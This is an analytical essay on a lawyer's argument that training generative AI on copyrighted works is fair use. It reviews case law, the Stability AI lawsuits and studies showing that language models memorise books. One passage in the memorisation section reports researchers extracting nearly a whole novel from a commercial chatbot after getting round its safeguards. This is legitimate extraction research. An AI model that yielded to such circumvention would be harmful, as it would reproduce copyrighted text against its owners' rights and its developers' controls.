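# Amir Ghavi's argument that training generative AI on copyrighted works is fair use

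## Who is Amir Ghavi, and what legal question does he address?

Amir Ghavi is a technology lawyer in New York who has defended AI developers in several US copyright lawsuits over generative AI. Generative AI models produce text, images, music or code on request. Developers train them on very large collections of existing work, much of it under copyright, often without asking the owners. Artists, authors and picture agencies began suing developers in the United States around the start of 2023. The developers' main defense has been fair use, the doctrine in section 107 of the US Copyright Act that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Ghavi has also argued to general audiences that fair use covers training.

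Hardly anyone disputes that training involves copying. In *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use*, Charlesworth (2025) attacks the developers' position but notes that its proponents concede the copying and argue instead that the machine learns only information that copyright does not cover. Ghavi therefore has to show that the law excuses the copying.

### Career and clients

Ghavi studied neuroscience and philosophy at Emory University and earned a law degree from Cornell in 2006, according to *Amir R. Ghavi*, his biography at his current firm, Paul Hastings. He spent nearly six years at the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher and then more than eight at Fried Frank, where he co-led the technology practice, The Global Legal Post reported in *Paul Hastings hires AI expert from Fried Frank in New York*. He made all his traceable public statements on fair use while at Fried Frank. *Amir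 Ghavi*, a 2023 conference biography from the Asian American Bar Association of New York (AABANY), lists him as chief outside counsel to Stability AI (the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion), the language-model developer Cohere and the photo-editing company Picsart.

Ghavi moved to Paul Hastings in February 2025. The firm announced that he would launch its Technology Transactions practice and named Microsoft, Bloomberg, Mistral AI, Cohere and Palantir as examples of his clients (Paul Hastings, 2025). It did not mention Stability AI. As of late 2026, he co-chairs the practice from New York, and the firm describes him as representing AI developers in copyright litigation.

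Ghavi argues as an advocate whose clients stand to lose a great deal if he is wrong. He can't easily concede in a magazine a point that they are contesting in court, and he is likely to choose the precedents and descriptions of the technology that most favor them. This doesn't make his argument unsound. The artists' lawyers also represent clients, and whether a precedent covers AI training depends on the precedent itself, not on who cites it.

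### Where he has made the case

AABANY describes Ghavi as a resource for the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times*, *WIRED* and *Billboard*, among others, but there is little record of what he has said about fair use. Searches returned nothing from 2022, the year Stable Diffusion came out.

Ghavi makes his argument most fully in *Fair use or foul play*, an essay for GZERO Media, a news outlet that covers world politics. The essay is undated, but Ghavi looks back on 2023 and ahead to 2024, which puts it at the end of 2023. He counts himself among the "defenders of the technology" and, according to the disclosure below the essay, represents AI developers in copyright suits. While still at Fried Frank, he was also interviewed for *AI goes to Court*, an episode of Provoke.fm's podcast The Futurists. No date or transcript is available, so the episode can't serve as evidence of what he argued.

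On 22 May 2024, Ghavi spoke at EmTech Digital, a conference that *MIT Technology Review* runs in Cambridge, Massachusetts. According to Benj Edwards's account, which survives in a repost, Creative Collaboration's *EmTech Digital 2024* (2024), Ghavi said legal scholars believe that the use of training data is fair use. He compared generative AI with the photocopier and the video recorder, which copyright owners had fought in court, and predicted that intellectual property suits would eventually diminish. Rappler's independent report includes the same comparison and prediction, and adds his count of 24 AI-related lawsuits in 2024 up to that point, most of them about intellectual property. His remark about scholars, at least as Edwards reports it, suggests more agreement than exists. Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the US Copyright Office, for example, thinks the argument for fair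 use fails.

Searches find no comment by Ghavi on fair use from after June 2025, when two federal judges in California gave what the law firm Baker Botts (2026) calls "the first judicial perspectives" on whether copying works to train generative models is fair use. MIT Technology Review's *Amir Ghavi* lists him as a speaker at its May 2025 conference but does not record what he said. A client alert he co-wrote in December 2025, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Challenging State AI Laws* (Ghavi, Glucksman and Katsuki, 2025), is about federal power over state regulation. His known argument therefore predates the June 2025 rulings and is a forecast of what courts would do.

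### The right to copy and its exceptions

Copyright law gives authors several exclusive rights over their original works, and the most relevant here is the right to reproduce them. Someone who makes an unauthorised copy can infringe that right even if they never show it to anyone. An owner who sues must prove that they own a valid copyright and that the defendant copied protected material, but not that the defendant meant any harm.

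Copyright protects only expression, meaning the particular words, lines or notes that the author chose. Anyone may use facts, ideas and concepts, and style is generally free to use too, so a painter may work in another painter's manner as long as she doesn't reproduce particular pictures. This helps AI developers, since much of what a model picks up is unprotected. But a computer can't analyse a photograph's unprotected features without first copying the whole photograph, including its expression, so developers still need fair use to cover that first copy.

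Section 107 mentions purposes such as criticism, news reporting, teaching and research as examples of fair use, and then gives four factors for a court to weigh. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, sets out the text in his lecture slides on AI and copyright. In substance the factors are:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work (a novel or a painting gets more protection than a table of facts);
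3. how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

No formula combines the four fair use factors. Baker Botts calls fair use "a famously fact-specific inquiry", and lawyers who followed the first suits against Stability AI made the same point about those cases. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) wrote that a court would still need to find out how transformative the use was, how much the developer had taken from any given work, and how the new images affected the market for the old ones. No single ruling can therefore establish that training as such is fair use, because a court decides about one developer, with one way of obtaining works and one body of evidence about harm.

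Fair use is an affirmative defence, so a developer sued for infringement must raise it and prove it, and missing evidence on a factor can hurt its case. The Supreme Court said this in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), which also made "transformative use" the centre of the first factor.

In *Campbell*, the rap group 2 Live Crew had recorded a commercial parody of Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman" after the publisher refused them a licence. A lower court had presumed that a commercial use was unfair. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that presumption and asked instead whether the new work merely takes the place of the original or "adds something new, with a further purpose or different character". A parody needs to borrow from its target to mock it, and few people buy one as a substitute for the song. The Court reasoned that the more transformative a use is, the less weight the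 other factors carry, including commercial purpose. Over the next three decades, many lower courts went further and treated almost any new meaning or message as transformative.

The Court limited this in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). The photographer Lynn Goldsmith took a portrait of the musician Prince in 1981, and Andy Warhol later based a series of silkscreens and drawings on it. When Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation licensed one of them to the publisher Condé Nast for a magazine cover, and Goldsmith received nothing. The foundation argued that Warhol had given the portrait a new meaning, but seven of the nine justices held that this was not enough. A film of a novel also adds new meaning, yet the Copyright Act reserves adaptations to the author. If new meaning always sufficed, authors would have little control over adaptations. The justices therefore looked at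 the specific use Goldsmith had challenged, the licence to Condé Nast. It was commercial, and it served substantially the same purpose as her photograph, which was to illustrate a magazine story about Prince. In such a case, the copier needs some further justification for the borrowing. The justices expressed no view on whether Warhol had acted fairly in making the pictures.

After *Warhol*, whether training is fair use depends heavily on how a court describes its purpose. The law review article *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* describes that purpose as the research and development of a new technology, a further purpose that no novel or photograph has. But if the purpose is to supply pictures to people who would otherwise have paid an illustrator, training begins to resemble the magazine cover use in *Warhol*.

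### Where training makes copies

Training a generative AI model involves copying at several stages. The developer of an image generator first collects pictures, usually by scraping, which means using software to download them from websites in bulk. Each download is a copy. The developer then stores the pictures with their captions as a dataset, which it may keep for years. Software resizes the images, converts them into a compact numerical form and adds random noise, making further copies, some of which last only moments. (With books, the software instead cleans the text and splits it into short units.) In the last stage, the computer loads working copies into memory in batches, has the model predict the noise or the next piece of text, measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Whether the finished weights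 are themselves a copy is a separate and much harder question, partly because of memorisation, in which a model stores some training material closely enough that it can be reproduced. The stages matter because a court may excuse the copying at one but not at another. Thompson Coburn's *Intermediate Copying and Fair Use* (2025) recounts how Judge William Alsup examined the developer Anthropic's process stage by stage in 2025.

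### The two suits against Stability AI

The artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz filed a lawsuit on behalf of a proposed class of artists in federal court in San Francisco on 13 January 2023. They sued Stability AI; Midjourney, which runs a rival image generator; and DeviantArt, an online art community that had released a generator built on Stable Diffusion. Stability AI later attached their complaint to a motion in the Getty Images case, and the full text is available on Justia under *Getty Images (US), Inc. v. Stability AI, Inc* (2023).

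The artists made four allegations, and the evidence for each differs. The first and simplest was that Stability AI had downloaded billions of copyrighted images without permission. This is an input claim, meaning a claim that copying works to train a model infringes copyright. The second was that the trained model, Stable Diffusion, contained "compressed copies" of those images and was therefore itself an infringing work. It is hard to believe that the model contains copies of every image, because its first public version was a file of about four gigabytes, or around two bytes for each of two billion pictures. It may still contain copies of some.

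The artists made an output claim, which alleges that what a model produces infringes copyright. They argued that the system stored compressed copies, so every picture it generated was a derivative work and the system was "merely a complex collage tool". If the premise about stored copies is wrong, this claim loses most of its support, and the artists would have to show that particular outputs resemble particular works.

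Finally, they alleged that the generated images compete with the originals. A customer who wanted a picture in a given artist's style once had to commission or license one, but could now type the artist's name instead. Copyright doesn't protect style, so the artists tied this complaint to copying. They said users got the imitation by drawing on the artist's works inside the model. The allegation doesn't need that theory to serve as evidence of market harm under the fourth fair use factor. Christopher Young, one of the artists' lawyers, told San Francisco Attorney Magazine that the fourth factor depends on whether the developers intended to replace artists in the market. That is narrower than the statute, which tests the effect on the market.

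The artists added claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, California's right of publicity and unfair competition law. US law generally requires the owner of an American work to register the copyright before suing, but where the complaint introduces the plaintiffs, it cites registrations only for Andersen, covering sixteen collections. Stability AI replied that the allegations misunderstood both the technology and the law, as Grant (2023) reported in *The Art Newspaper*.

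Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in Delaware on 3 February 2023. Getty Images' *Complaint* (2023) alleges that Stability AI copied more than 12 million photographs. Getty Images' *Amended Complaint* names the British company Stability AI Ltd. as a defendant alongside the American one, and alleges that Stability AI also took the captions and metadata to build a competing business. Twelve million is under one per cent of the billions of images that the artists alleged, but Getty's photographs came with captions, and a model that turns words into pictures has to learn from captioned pictures. Getty also charges others a licence fee that Stability AI did not pay, so it can argue a more concrete loss under the fourth fair use factor than most individual artists can.

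Getty also made trademark claims. Some of Stable Diffusion's images reproduced Getty's watermark, according to the summary in Akin Gump's *Getty Images, Inc. Files Suit Against Stability AI Over IP Infringement* (2023). A garbled watermark on a new picture is good evidence that Getty's photographs were in the training data, because the model must have learned the mark from images that carried it. It is much weaker evidence that the picture copies any one photograph. Getty brought a parallel case in London, but English law has no general fair use defence, so the outcome there has little bearing on Ghavi's argument. In the American suits, neither Getty nor the artists had to disprove fair use in their complaints, because Stability AI had to raise and prove that defence.

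## How does Ghavi argue that training is fair use?

Ghavi doesn't number the points in his GZERO Media essay. Put in order, they make an argument of six steps:

1. Copyright suits over AI contain input claims and output claims, and these raise separate questions. This step serves none of the four factors. It isolates training as a question of its own.
2. Developers train a model to find patterns in text and other content and so build a "computer-based reasoning engine". They do not aim to infringe the originals or replace them in the market. This serves the first factor (purpose), and Ghavi also uses it for the fourth (market effect).
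3. Training may take in a whole work, but it focuses on the "factual and functional elements", which copyright doesn't protect. This serves the second and third factors (the nature of the work and the amount taken) and supports the first.
4. Courts have allowed developers to copy entire books and articles to build tools for semantic analysis, search and plagiarism detection. This serves the first and third factors.
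5. A model that operates correctly does not reproduce or distribute the works in their original form. This serves the third and fourth factors.
6. The fear that unpaid copying will devalue creative work is "overblown". This serves the fourth factor.

The conclusion depends mostly on steps 2 and 3. If training only extracts unprotected facts and patterns from works, and does so to build something new, the developer has a strong argument about the purpose of the use and a good answer to the objection that it copied entire works. Step 4 adds legal authority if the older cases extend to generative AI. Step 3 also depends on step 5, because a model that can reproduce a chapter has kept the author's wording as well as the facts. Step 6 needs separate support, because a use can damage the market for a work even if the model never reproduces anything.

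Both main steps have gaps. In step 2 Ghavi describes what developers intend, but the fourth factor concerns effects, and a company can displace illustrators without meaning to. A new purpose may not be enough under the first factor either. Copyright Alliance's *Reply Comments* (2023), filed for copyright owners, read *Warhol* to mean that a transformative purpose does not control the outcome. Ghavi doesn't mention *Warhol*, though the Supreme Court had decided it earlier that year.

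Step 3 is more accurate about what models mostly retain than about training. During training, a language model has to predict the author's actual next words, and an author's wording is protected expression. The second fair use factor also concerns the nature of the whole work, so a novel is still highly creative even if the developer wants only its grammar.

Stability AI, Ghavi's client, took a similar position in a submission to the US Copyright Office in autumn 2023, calling training "an acceptable, transformative and socially beneficial use of existing content", according to Complete Music Update's *Tech companies insist training AI models with existing content is fair use* (2023). OpenAI and Google made similar submissions. Ben Brooks, then Stability AI's head of public policy, had already given senators the company's version of step 3 in *Response to questions from Senator Tillis for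 Mr. Ben Brooks* (2023), writing that models learn "unprotectable and non-expressive ideas, facts, and structures". When Tillis asked how *Warhol* affected the claim, Brooks restated the company's belief that training is fair use and did not discuss the ruling.

### Betamax and output claims

Ghavi uses the Supreme Court's 1984 ruling on Sony's Betamax video recorder only against output claims. In an ordinary output claim, a court has to compare works pair by pair for substantial similarity, which is slow. Plaintiffs could avoid this by showing that AI models are "inherently infringing machines", but Ghavi thinks *Betamax* makes that nearly impossible.

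In that case, copyright owners tried to hold Sony responsible for copies that its customers made at home. The Court refused because the recorder was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", such as recording a broadcast to watch it later. The Court limited this protection in *Grokster* (2005) by holding a distributor of file-sharing software liable for encouraging its users to infringe. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) summarises both rulings.

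*Betamax* has become more useful to AI companies since Ghavi wrote. In *Cox v. Sony*, decided in March 2026, the Court held that an internet provider is not liable merely because it knows that some customers will infringe. It is liable only if it induced the infringement or tailored its service to infringement. The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make it harder to hold AI companies liable for what their users do. Sony had no further dealings with people who bought its recorders, whereas a chatbot provider serves its customers continuously. AEI's *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision* notes that after *Cox*, *Betamax*'s protection covers continuing services too.

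All three cases concern liability for copies that somebody else made. In training, the developer makes the copies, so *Betamax* doesn't defeat an input claim, and Ghavi doesn't argue that it does. Even against an output claim, it helps only if the user is the infringer. The owner of a video recorder chooses what to record, but a model can produce a passage that the user never supplied, because the developer trained it on the book. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) think the case against the developer is stronger when a simple prompt produces the infringing text, and weaker when a user has to make hundreds of attempts. How much *Betamax* protects a developer therefore depends partly on how much its model has memorised.

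### Do models reproduce what they were trained on?

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight language models (models whose weights anyone can download) on 200 books. The sample came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers are known to have used. The researchers drew half of the 200 at random and picked the rest, including popular titles, obscure ones, and books by authors who were suing Meta.

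Their method was to take a passage of 100 tokens, which are words or parts of words, and give the model the first 50. They then calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They moved ten characters along and repeated this to the end of the book. The probability for a passage is the product of the probabilities of its 50 tokens:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

This number is tiny unless the model gives every token a probability close to 100%. At 90% per token, it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%. To check that luck couldn't produce such scores, they ran the test on books published after Meta had trained its Llama models. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing came close to the threshold.

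Most models had memorised little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B was the major exception. It had memorised only about 0.6% of passages in Books3 on average, but extractable passages covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and 49% of *The Alchemist*. Coverage was below 0.4% for *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. When the researchers prompted the model with just the opening words of *Harry Potter*, it generated a nearly exact copy of the entire book. Defendants like to cite low averages, but an infringement suit is about particular works, and a model with a low average can still have memorised a famous novel completely.

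We can't infer from these figures what share of all books a model has memorised, because the researchers tested only about 0.1% of Books3 and picked half of the sample themselves. The figures may also be too low for some books. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when the researchers used much longer prompts.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards that these open models lacked. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in August and September 2025, counting only nearly exact runs of at least 100 words. They recovered about 77% of the first *Harry Potter* book from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from xAI's Grok 3 without getting round any refusals. They recovered almost the whole book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only after getting round its safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced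 4%. For most of the copyrighted books they tried, they recovered 10% or less, even though they had mainly chosen books that Llama was known to have memorised.

Checking only for exact matches misses copies with small changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that Llama 2 70B had a below 0.1% chance of continuing one passage of Virginia Woolf's *Orlando* word for word, but about a 41% chance of producing a version within five edits of the original. Ghavi says only that models won't reproduce works in their "original form", but a court looking for substantial similarity would also consider near-exact copies.

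One widely discussed figure is less reliable than these. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, gave three leading models extra training on novels and reported that the models then reproduced up to 85–90% of other copyrighted books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objected that this percentage includes matches of only five words, when the accepted minimum is about 37. The prompts were also detailed summaries of the passages, so a good model could have rebuilt short phrases from them. Liu and colleagues' breakdown partly supports the objection: when they trained a model on one author and tested it on others, about three quarters of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words. But they also obtained runs of more than 460 words, and Cooper accepts the long runs as genuine extraction.

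OpenAI told the Copyright Office in 2023 that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and Brooks told the Senate much the same about Stability AI's models. That is false as a general statement about language models, but none of these studies tested Stable Diffusion. Ghavi attributes the opposite theory to the artists and compares it to a droplet found everywhere in the ocean. That theory is no better supported, since Cooper and colleagues found little extractable text from most of the books they tested.

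Ghavi is more careful than the companies, because he says only that a model will not reproduce works "if operating correctly". If a model that recites a novel is by definition malfunctioning, the statement can't be wrong, but it gives a court no information about how often models recite novels. If Ghavi is predicting that well-made models don't do it, Llama 3.1 70B, which nobody had tampered with, is a counterexample for some books. Memorisation also depends on choices that developers make, such as whether to remove duplicates from the training data. Since the developer has to prove fair use, it is fair to expect it to show what it did to prevent memorisation and how well that worked.

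The phrase also leaves open whether fair use covers text that stays inside the model. Cooper and colleagues think a developer has a strong fair use argument if its model has memorised a work but produces only non-infringing outputs. The argument is harder to make for a company that releases the model itself, because the memorised text is released with it. This could matter to Stability AI, whose business relies on open models, if its image models have memorised particular pictures.

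Still, memorisation weakens step 3 more than it weakens the argument about the fourth factor. A model that stores a novel nearly word for word has kept more than facts. But the novelist doesn't necessarily lose sales, because there are easier ways to pirate a book.

### Cameras and the market for originals

In step 6 Ghavi argues that human creators and curators become more valuable as content multiplies, because people need arbiters of taste. He cites photography, where digital cameras and smartphones enormously increased the number of photographs, yet the market for fine art film photography "hasn't softened". He gives no sales figures. Brooks had made the same comparison for Stability AI that August, telling senators that smartphones "didn't destroy photography". Ghavi also names two artists who have used AI in their work, Alexander Reben and Sougwen Chung.

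The comparison is weak. Fine art film photography is about the safest market Ghavi could have picked. Collectors pay for a particular photographer's print, but a company that needs a picture of a handshake for its website doesn't care who took it. Camera makers also did not have to copy millions of photographs to build a camera. The fourth factor concerns the market for the works the developer copied, so a general rise in the value of human taste would not help a stock photographer whose licence sales had collapsed.

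The best-known objection to this step came from Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who ran Stability AI's audio team and had led the development of Stable Audio, a music generator trained on licensed recordings. He resigned in November 2023 because he couldn't change the company's view of fair use. In *Why I just resigned from my job in generative AI*, he quoted the fourth factor and argued that generative models "can clearly be used to create works that compete" with those they learned from. He told Smith (2023) in *Stability AI's outgoing head of audio reckons GenAI is broken* that models were already replacing some of the demand for originals. Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, replied that fair use "supports creative development", according to the BBC's *AI chief quits over 'exploitative' copyright row*.

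Newton-Rex knew what the models could do, and he had no obvious commercial reason to attack his employer. But his legal reasoning is too quick. He goes straight from competition to the conclusion that training isn't fair use, although courts weigh all four factors. It was also unsettled at the time whether competition from works that copy nothing in particular counts as market harm, a theory known as market dilution. He doesn't offer sales figures either. But he addresses the *potential* market for the originals, which the statute mentions, while Ghavi's example shows only that one small market survived a different technology.

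Ghavi also leaves out the market for training data. DMLA, a trade body for picture licensing, told the Copyright Office that its members were already licensing content for training. A developer that copies without paying deprives them of that income, even if no customer prefers a generated picture to a real one. This argument is somewhat circular, because owners are entitled to the fee only if training requires permission, which is the question in dispute.

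### Science, China and Congress

Ghavi ends with a policy argument. He thinks courts would have to break with decades of precedent to rule for the artists, but he recognises that Congress could amend the Copyright Act to exclude AI from fair use. He calls such an amendment misguided because it would burden training in the United States and so concede AI supremacy to rivals such as China, and because it would be an affront to the advancement of science, which the Constitution makes a guiding principle of copyright.

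Ghavi's constitutional argument is incomplete. The clause gives Congress the power to promote "the Progress of Science and useful Arts" by granting authors exclusive rights for a limited time, so the artists can rely on it too. They would say that people make less new work if companies can use that work to build competing products without paying.

The argument about competition with China has gained political force since 2023. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* quotes the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's judgement that China has laid the foundations to become the leading power in science and technology, and notes that fear of losing the AI race had reached Congress by 2025. The argument is more relevant to legislators than to judges, since national competitiveness isn't one of the four fair use factors. It also depends on the assumption that licensing would slow American developers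 down substantially.

That may be true of the largest models. The U.S. Copyright Office reports warnings that it would be impractical for anyone to license the volume and variety of work these systems need (introduction to *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, reproduced in Library Learning Space, 2025). Newton-Rex's team did license its training music, from the production library AudioSparx, in return for a share of revenue. But licensing one music library is much easier than licensing the two billion captioned images used to train Stable Diffusion, and Newton-Rex accepted that the arrangement wouldn't suit everyone.

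Congress would also have more options than Ghavi considers. Brooks pointed senators to Singapore, Japan and the European Union, which have all passed copyright exceptions that cover AI training. Under one of the European exceptions, owners can opt out by marking their work in a form that software can read. Developers may use any work whose owner has not opted out, without negotiating a licence for each one.

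## Do the precedents on search engines and software cover generative AI?

Ghavi's fourth step depends on older rulings about semantic analysis, search and plagiarism detection, but he doesn't name them in the GZERO Media essay. The plagiarism case is almost certainly *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), about the essay checker Turnitin. The search cases are probably *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014) and *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), since he mentions the copying of entire books. "Semantic analysis" may refer to the research on word frequencies that Google's scans made possible, which the court in the Google case also considered transformative.

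Searches find no interview in which Ghavi names *Authors Guild v. Google* or relies on intermediate copying (copying a work as a step towards making something else). Other defenders of AI training cite the software cases on intermediate copying, *Sega v. Accolade* (1992) and *Sony v. Connectix* (2000). Charlesworth lists *Google*, *HathiTrust* and *Sega* among the precedents that AI companies invoke. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, cites *Google* and *Atari v. Nintendo*, a 1992 software case (EFF 2025). Its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026) cites *Google* and *iParadigms*.

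Ghavi's phrase "factual and functional elements" is close to the court's statement in *Sega* that copyright does not extend to a work's "functional or factual aspects". But that is ordinary copyright law, and he could have taken it from many other sources.

### Software that reads whole works

Four high school students sued the company behind Turnitin. Their schools gave a zero to anyone who didn't submit assignments through the site, and Turnitin kept each paper to check later ones against it. Around 7,000 institutions subscribed, and their students submitted about 125,000 papers a day. Writing for a unanimous panel in *A.V. v. iParadigms, LLC*, Judge Traxler (2009) held that the archive was fair use. Turnitin added nothing to the papers, but giving a work a new function can be enough to make a use transformative. The students had written fiction and poetry, which normally get strong protection,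 but this didn't help them because the software only compared typed characters and no employee read the papers.

The archive didn't replace anyone's essay either. At most, it made the essays harder to sell to students who wanted to cheat. Traxler held that copyright does not protect against that kind of harm, because it comes from reduced demand for the work and not from a substitute.

Ghavi's phrase "train plagiarism detection software" makes the Turnitin case sound more like AI training than it was. Turnitin turned each paper into a digital fingerprint and looked for matches. As the court described it, the system didn't learn to write or do anything else from the papers.

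HathiTrust was a shared archive of books that university libraries had let Google scan. The U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust*, reports that the archive had about eighty member institutions and more than ten million works. Tushnet (2014) explains in *Success has many copies* that a public search normally returned only page numbers and the number of times a term appeared. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that the search service was fair use. A list of page numbers serves a different purpose from a book, and the libraries could not have offered a full-text search without copying the full text.

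Google went further and showed people some of the text. It had scanned more than 20 million books, and its free search displayed "snippets", each normally an eighth of a page. In the Second Circuit's *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015), Judge Pierre Leval readily approved the search function and spent more effort on the snippets. A search showed at most three per book, and repeating it produced the same three. Google permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten, or about 22% of the text. Researchers employed by the plaintiffs' lawyers spent weeks trying different search words but never uncovered as much as 16% of any book, and the fragments they found were scattered. Leval added that a continuous block of 16% would "raise a very different question".

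Leval gave three reasons that matter for AI. A copier needs a justification for taking someone's expression, and Google's was that it provided information about the books that people couldn't otherwise get. Copying an entire book matters less than how much of it the public can see. Finally, Leval accepted that snippets would cost authors some sales, but many would be lost because a snippet supplied a fact, which the author doesn't own. For example, a student who learns from a snippet that Franklin Roosevelt caught polio in 1921 may no longer need the biography.

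Rosenthal, Goldman and colleagues (2015), lawyers for the Authors Guild, asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. They told the justices in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that three federal appeals courts now accepted verbatim copying for a "non-expressive purpose". The Court declined to hear the case in 2016. The principle therefore has good support in the appeals courts, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on it.

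### Copying code to reach what copyright leaves free

Accolade made video games and wanted them to run on Sega's Genesis console. It considered a licence, but Sega insisted on being the exclusive manufacturer of all of Accolade's games. So Accolade bought a console and three Sega cartridges and converted the machine code into a form that programmers could read. Its engineers compared the three programs to work out what the console required, and described those requirements in a manual. Accolade then used the manual to adapt its own games, most of which it had already developed for other machines. The only Sega code in them was a header of 20 to 25 bytes, in games of at least 500,000 bytes.

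Judge Reinhardt (1992), in *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc*, held that intermediate copies can infringe copyright, so Accolade needed a defence for its printouts of Sega's code even if its finished games infringed nothing. He found the copying to be fair use because it was the only way to reach unprotected parts of the program and Accolade had a legitimate reason to want them. If the law forbade such copying, Sega would in practice control the console's interface, which copyright doesn't protect. Reinhardt left Sega free to sue over the finished games, much as Ghavi separates input claims from output claims.

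In *Connectix*, the same court, the Ninth Circuit, extended this to a more direct rival. Connectix repeatedly copied the PlayStation's built-in software while developing a program that let people play PlayStation games on a Macintosh. The finished program contained none of Sony's code. The judges accepted that Sony might sell fewer consoles, but held that copyright gave it no monopoly over the machines that play its games.

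These two rulings bind federal trial judges in California, where the artists sued Stability AI. A judge there may find the Google, HathiTrust and iParadigms rulings persuasive but does not have to follow them.

### One novel in two systems

Suppose Google scans a 300-page novel about a lighthouse keeper, extracts the text and builds an index. At eight snippets to a page, the novel has 2,400 snippets. Someone who searches it for "lantern" sees at most three of them, or about 0.1% of the novel. The results page may also list libraries that hold the book and places to buy it.

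An AI developer also copies the whole novel, probably more than once. According to Judge Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* in the Anthropic case, the company put books into a central library, then copied selections into "data mixes" for training. It kept the library copies, even those it had decided not to train on. Google also kept its scans, but for its search service and partly to improve its text recognition, so a permanent general-purpose library needs a separate justification.

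During training, the model estimates the probability p of each next token in the novel, and a standard measure of its error is −ln p. If the author writes that the keeper "unlatched" the dawn and the model gave that word a 2% chance, the error is about 3.9. If the model gave it a 50% chance, the error is about 0.7. Training therefore scores the model on how well it predicts the author's own words. But the model trains on an enormous number of texts, and most of the reduction in total error comes from learning what those texts have in common.

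| | Google Books | Text model | Sega |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the company copy? | The whole novel | The whole novel, often several times | Three whole game programs |
| Why? | To show where words appear in the novel | To learn patterns for generating text | To find out what the console required |
| What does the public receive? | Word counts and a few snippets | New text, and sometimes passages from the novel | New games with a tiny piece of Sega's code |
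| Does it compete with the original? | Barely | It can, if people use it to write fiction | Yes, but as a different game |

No single precedent gives defenders of AI everything they need. Google copied expressive works for a product that didn't compete with them, while Accolade made a competing product but had copied code only to learn how Sega's console worked. A text model learns from expressive works and can then produce works that compete with them. Its defenders therefore have to combine the two lines of cases, and none of these courts had to decide whether copying of that kind is fair use.

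The argument from necessity is also weaker for training. Google could not make a book searchable without copying that book, and Accolade could learn how Genesis games started up only from Genesis games. A developer may need millions of books, but it can do without any particular one. The lighthouse novelist can fairly ask why the developer had to copy her book. A defender can answer that if every author could make this objection, there would be no collection left. That is a reasonable argument about the system as a whole, but it differs from the one that won in *Sega*.

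Reinhardt also gave computer programs less protection than "more traditional literary works", because people can't inspect a program's unprotected parts without copying it. Anyone can learn a novel's ideas by reading it, so the comparison with *Sega* is weaker there. It works better for statistical patterns across a million novels, which no human can collect by reading.

### Does training use the expression itself?

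Charlesworth calls generative AI "exactly the opposite" of the technologies in these cases, because developers copy works in order to exploit their expressive content. The Copyright Office took a similar view in its May 2025 report. It did not accept that training is inherently non-expressive, since language models learn how authors express themselves through the selection and arrangement of words. The Office concluded that fair use depends on context (Fortune, 2025), but it thought that training a general-purpose model on a large and varied dataset would often be transformative. It therefore rejected Ghavi's premise that training is non-expressive while accepting part of the conclusion he drew from it.

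Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory who developed the theory of non-expressive use, gives the best answer to Charlesworth. Sag (2024) asks whether generative AI fits that theory. In his theory, copyright protects an author's interest in communicating original expression to the public, so software can copy a novel without interfering with that interest if nobody receives the novel's expression as a result. This explains iParadigms well. The court called Turnitin's use of the students' poems "completely unrelated to expressive content", even though Turnitin processed every character.

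Sag and Charlesworth are partly addressing different questions. Sag asks what reaches readers, while Charlesworth asks what makes the copies valuable to the developer. She has identified a real difference between generative AI and the earlier technologies. Turnitin would work just as well if every essay were badly written, and Google can index a bad novel as well as a good one. But a model that learns from well-written novels will probably write better than one that learns from bad ones, so the developer benefits from the quality of the expression.

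I don't expect a court to find that difference decisive by itself, because human novelists benefit from good writing in the same way and owe nobody a fee for it. But a court can't simply repeat what Traxler said about Turnitin. Sag doesn't think the label settles the matter either. He separately considers whether the developer had lawful access to the works, and what he calls "pervasive or systematic indirect expressive substitution". The second is close to the artists' complaint about competition.

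Charlesworth also objects that models tend to produce infringing copies of their training works. Edward Lee, a law professor who thinks training is generally fair use, conceded to the Senate Judiciary Committee that a model which routinely produces infringing outputs might not qualify, "even in the training", if its guardrails are inadequate (Lee (2025)). The Copyright Office likewise thought copying whole works is easier to excuse when the developer effectively limits what the model can reproduce.

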